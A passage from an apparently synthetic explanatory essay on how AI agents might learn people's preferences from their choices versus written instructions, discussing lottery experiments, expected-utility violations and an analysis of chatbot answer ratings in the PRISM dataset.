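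The regret rate also leaves out lost opportunities. In the shopping experiment, people who bought nothing received no further information and had nothing to return. A chatbot that talked every customer out of buying would have a regret rate of zero, but its utility would be zero too, compared with 0.43 for the chatbot trained with hindsight. Similarly, someone who follows advice to turn down a job may never learn that she would have loved it.

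Asking for feedback more than once would help to separate these explanations. *Stayin' Aligned Over Time* (2026) argues for collecting feedback over a longer period, because a single rating can mislead when the consequences of advice take time to appear. A company could ask the user when she receives the advice, after she has acted but before she knows the result, and again when she knows it. If her approval falls before she knows the result, the result can't have caused the fall.

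Simulation can also reduce the effect of luck by showing raters many possible outcomes instead of one. A rater who sees that a product would suit nine buyers in ten has less reason to blame the chatbot for recommending it to the tenth.

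## Lottery choices and written instructions: when choices inform better than words

Unlike a shopper who has to trust a chatbot's description of a television's resolution, someone choosing between two lotteries can see every prize and its probability. If nobody recommends either lottery and her pay depends on her choice, she has little reason to choose the one she likes less.

Written instructions can leave out something important. Ellis and Huang (2026), in *Should I State or Should I Show?*, give the example of a traveller who tells an AI agent to buy the cheapest flight from Melbourne to Washington. The agent may book one with an extremely long layover, which she would have ruled out if she had thought of it. Their experiment tested whether an agent learns more about a person from her choices or from her instructions.

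### Thirteen choices against a written description

Each participant first chose one lottery from each of 13 pairs. She then wrote instructions for an AI agent that would choose for her in similar problems. She could look back at her earlier choices while she wrote, and she had to spend at least a minute writing. She also decided whether an agent acting for her should receive her choices or her instructions. Finally, she chose from 13 new pairs herself.

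Ellis and Huang gave the first 13 choices to one agent and the instructions to another, both running on the language model Claude Opus 4.5. They then counted how many of the new choices each agent predicted.

Each participant's bonus came from one lottery among the new pairs. A random draw determined who had chosen it: the participant, the agent given her choices, the agent given her instructions, or whichever of the two agents she had picked. She therefore had a reason to take every task seriously. She didn't know that her new choices would serve as the test, so she had no reason to make them fit her instructions.

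The results cover 267 people. Ellis and Huang excluded anyone who wrote nothing useful and anyone who pasted text into their instructions, because pasted text might have come from an AI.

| Kind of question | Agent with choices | Agent with instructions |
|---|---|---|
| All 13 new pairs | 74% | 71% |
| Easy | 99% | 95% |
| Hard | 69% | 67% |
| Tests for inconsistent attitudes to risk | 70% | 66% |

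The overall difference is statistically clear, but it amounts to less than half a choice out of 13. Ellis and Huang found a similar difference when they repeated the analysis with GPT-5.4. An agent that saw only two of a person's choices did as well as one that read her instructions.

A single lottery choice can reveal a lot. Suppose a person values a prize of x dollars at x^s, where s is 1 if she cares only about the average payment and lower if she dislikes risk. She prefers a sure $3 to an 80% chance of $4 if

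3^s > 0.8 × 4^s

which is true when s is below about 0.78. Ellis and Huang fitted a model of this kind to each person's first 13 choices, using the logistic rule to allow for mistakes. It predicted 75% of the new choices, about as well as the language model did. The experiment suits the logistic rule, because the analyst knows exactly which options the person had and nothing on the screen favours either one.

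Even a perfect model would probably score below 100%, since people sometimes change their answers to the same question, as they did in the kidney study.

### Why the instructions predicted less

The instructions predicted only 70% of the choices that participants had just made and could still look at. Ellis and Huang think the main reason is that people find it hard to put their preferences into words. To test this, they had Claude write instructions from each person's choices, with the same information and guidance that the person had received. Claude's instructions predicted 80% of the original choices and 73% of the new ones, which was not significantly different from the 74% of new choices predicted from the original choices themselves. Claude's instructions were also longer, averaging 1,546 characters compared with 239 for the participants' instructions.

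This is good evidence that a written description can contain as much useful information as the choices. It is weaker evidence that participants failed to say what they wanted. Claude wrote its instructions to fit the choices, whereas a participant may have described how she would like to choose. Suppose she wrote "take the higher average" but had chosen a sure $3 over an 80% chance of $4, which is worth $3.20 on average. Her instructions describe her behaviour badly, but she may still endorse them.

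The easy questions are less open to this doubt. In one, the first lottery paid $15 or $11.50 with equal probability, and the second paid $15.50 with 25% probability and $2.50 otherwise. Few people would choose the second on reflection, so an agent that read someone's instructions and picked it had probably misunderstood her.

### Picking the better agent

The agent with the choices did better for about half of the participants, the agent with the instructions did better for about a quarter, and the two tied for the rest. Participants could not tell which group they were in. Most (82%) picked the agent they expected to do at least as well as the other, but they overestimated the difference between the agents and picked the better one no more often than chance. On average, participants who preferred to rely on their instructions had written less accurate ones than those who preferred to rely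 on their choices.

Part of this may be due to chance. The two agents made different predictions for only 3.3 of the 13 new pairs on average, so one or two choices could decide which agent predicted better. A longer test might show that some people had judged correctly. Still, a company could not assume from these results that users offered both ways of teaching an agent would pick the better one.

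### When a correct prediction repeats a mistake

Some of the questions tested *expected utility theory*, the standard economic theory of rational choice under risk. According to this theory, a lottery is worth the average of the values of its prizes, weighted by their probabilities. One pair of questions was:

- a sure $3, or an 80% chance of $4
- a 25% chance of $3, or a 20% chance of $4

The second question divides every chance of winning by four. That multiplies both sides of the inequality above by 0.25, so someone who prefers the $3 lottery in one question should prefer it in the other. Many people instead take the sure $3 in the first question and the 20% chance of $4 in the second. No value of s, and no other fixed values for the prizes, can explain both choices.

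People who departed from the theory more often were harder to predict, especially from their instructions. Ellis and Huang estimate that for participants who never departed from it, the agent given choices was 78% accurate and the agent given instructions was 77% accurate. For participants who departed from it in all four of the ways the questions could detect, the figures were 67% and 61%. However, the evidence that the gap widens is only marginally significant.

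An agent that correctly predicts the switch from $3 to $4 serves the person well only if she would stand by it. She might have a good reason to switch, since turning down a sure $3 and ending up with nothing would be painful, whereas in the second question she will probably win nothing whichever option she chooses. But she might also compare the two questions and decide that she had made a mistake, as Leonard Savage did with similar gambles.

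Nielsen and Rehbeck (2022), in *When Choices Are Mistakes*, tested which reaction is more common. They offered 110 people the chance to let rules of rational choice, including the one that these two questions test, decide for them. Participants accepted such rules about 85% of the time, but accepted rules that prescribed the opposite only about 10% of the time. Their later lottery choices often broke the rules they had accepted. When the researchers pointed out a conflict, participants changed their choices to fit the rule in 47% of cases and gave up the rule in 13%. In most of the remaining cases, they changed neither.

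Herweg, Hippel and colleagues (2026) suspected in *Axiom Preferences and Choice Mistakes under Risk* that this design favoured the rules, since almost any sensible rule looks attractive beside its opposite. They removed the opposites and displayed the lotteries so that people could see reasons to break a rule, such as avoiding regret. They also let everyone revise their decisions, including people who had never accepted the rule. Among the violations with a clear interpretation, about 70% were intentional and 30% were mistakes. They did not test the rule that people break in the $3 and $4 questions, but they did test a closely related one.

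The two results suggest that whether people endorse an inconsistent choice depends partly on how someone presents the conflict to them. An agent can't tell from either percentage, or from a particular person's choices, whether that person's switch was a mistake.

### Consistency over half an hour

Ellis and Huang's experiment is the strongest evidence in any of these cases for learning from choices, but it measures whether people choose consistently, not whether they endorse their choices. Participants' later choices were the standard of truth, and the whole session took 27 minutes on average. A habit such as always going for the largest prize could easily last that long, and an agent that copied it would score well. No one proposed a lottery while participants were choosing, so the experiment didn't test how well an agent would learn from people's responses to its own suggestions.

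Ellis and Huang point out that lotteries also exclude some common reasons why people's words and choices conflict, such as giving too much weight to the present or wanting to make a good impression. Those reasons matter in a social feed, where an agent that predicted clicks more accurately might serve users worse.

### What people reward in a chatbot's answers

Ratings of chatbot answers are a harder test, because answers differ in many more ways than lotteries do. Chen, Zheng and Zhu (2026), in *Abstract Priorities, Concrete Rewards*, analysed PRISM, a public dataset from late 2023. The 1,396 participants first said how important various qualities of an AI's answers were to them, then held about six conversations each. Up to four models answered the same opening message, and the participant rated every answer from 1 to 100. The analysis covers seven of the qualities and 29,347 of the answers.

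The table shows how ratings changed when an answer had more of a feature, compared with other answers to the same message. "More" means one standard deviation more, with the other features and the model held constant.

| Feature of the answer | Change in rating |
|---|---|
| Length | +5.6 |
| Relevance to the message | +3.7 |
| Lists and headings | +1.9 |
| Coherence | +1.6 |
| Phrases expressing caution | +0.1 |
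| Refusals and disclaimers | −2.1 |

The survey had included no questions about length, lists or refusals. Participants had given their highest average importance scores to helpfulness (90 out of 100) and to being factual and informative (89), while safety averaged 81.

Chen and colleagues measured each quality with a simple feature of the text, such as the number of cautionary phrases for safety. On average, people who gave a quality higher priority did not give significantly more credit for its matching feature. But they did give higher ratings to models that other participants had perceived as strong on that quality. The number of cautionary phrases had little connection with how safe people found an answer. Part of the apparent conflict between people's stated priorities and their ratings therefore came from the researchers' measures, although the perceptions were also more reliable because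 they averaged many people's judgements.

Participants also saw longer answers as more factual and informative. They may have been right, since a longer answer has room for more facts, or they may have mistaken length for quality. The study didn't independently check accuracy. The median answer was 57 words long, so the result doesn't show that people would want today's much longer answers to be even longer.

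Participants' specific requests about length predicted how much weight they gave it in later ratings, but their general ranking of the seven qualities did not. Those who asked for shorter answers in earlier conversations gave length less weight, and those who asked for longer answers gave it more. The program that searched their comments for such requests missed most of them, so it is uncertain how well requests predict ratings.

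None of this improved predictions about individuals by much. A model with no personal information ranked 65.8% of pairs of answers correctly. Adding a person's stated priorities did not detectably improve accuracy, and neither did using her other ratings to learn how much weight she gave each feature. Adding her specific requests raised accuracy by 0.13 percentage points, while a better model of people in general raised it by 1.11 points.

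Choices therefore lost the advantage they had in the lottery experiment. A few lottery choices can place a person on a single scale from cautious to bold, but six conversations have to be enough to estimate how much she cares about a dozen features, which can vary with the question she asked. People did differ in lasting ways, especially in their preferences about length, but weights estimated from half of a person's conversations were almost uncorrelated with those from the other half (0.02). Chen and colleagues showed in simulations that so few conversations would produce this result even if her preferences were stable.

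### Using words and choices to check each other

Giving an agent both a person's choices and their written instructions may not improve its predictions. When Ellis and Huang did this, the result depended on how the model resolved conflicts between the two sources, and Claude was more likely than GPT-5.4 to follow the instructions. In the PRISM data, adding general priorities to a model that already had people's specific requests lowered its accuracy by 0.33 percentage points.

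Conflicts between the sources show where an agent should be less confident. In the lottery experiment, the two agents disagreed about 26% of the new choices. Their overall scores imply that they were right about 80% of the time when they agreed. When they disagreed, the agent with the choices was right only about 56% of the time, little better than chance. An agent could therefore act alone when both sources agree and ask the person when they don't. At the experiment's rate of disagreement, it would ask about roughly one decision in four, which would be a nuisance for groceries but reasonable for non-refundable flights.

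Past choices can fill gaps in instructions. If the traveller has always paid extra to avoid long layovers, her bookings reveal the condition she forgot to mention. Instructions can also show that a pattern of behaviour is not what a person wants. *Reflections and New Directions for Human-Centered Large Language Models* (2026) gives the example of someone learning a new subject who often asks a chatbot for direct answers. An assistant that learned only from those requests would keep supplying answers. If the learner has also said that she wants to solve problems herself, the assistant has a reason to offer a hint first.

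An agent could also describe the pattern it has found in a person's choices and ask her to correct it. It might point out that she took a sure $3 over an 80% chance of $4, then preferred a 20% chance of $4 to a 25% chance of $3, and ask whether she wants to keep both choices. Her answer may depend on how the agent asks, so the agent should present keeping both choices and changing either one as equally acceptable. It could then ask again on another day, before using her answer to make a decision she can't reverse.
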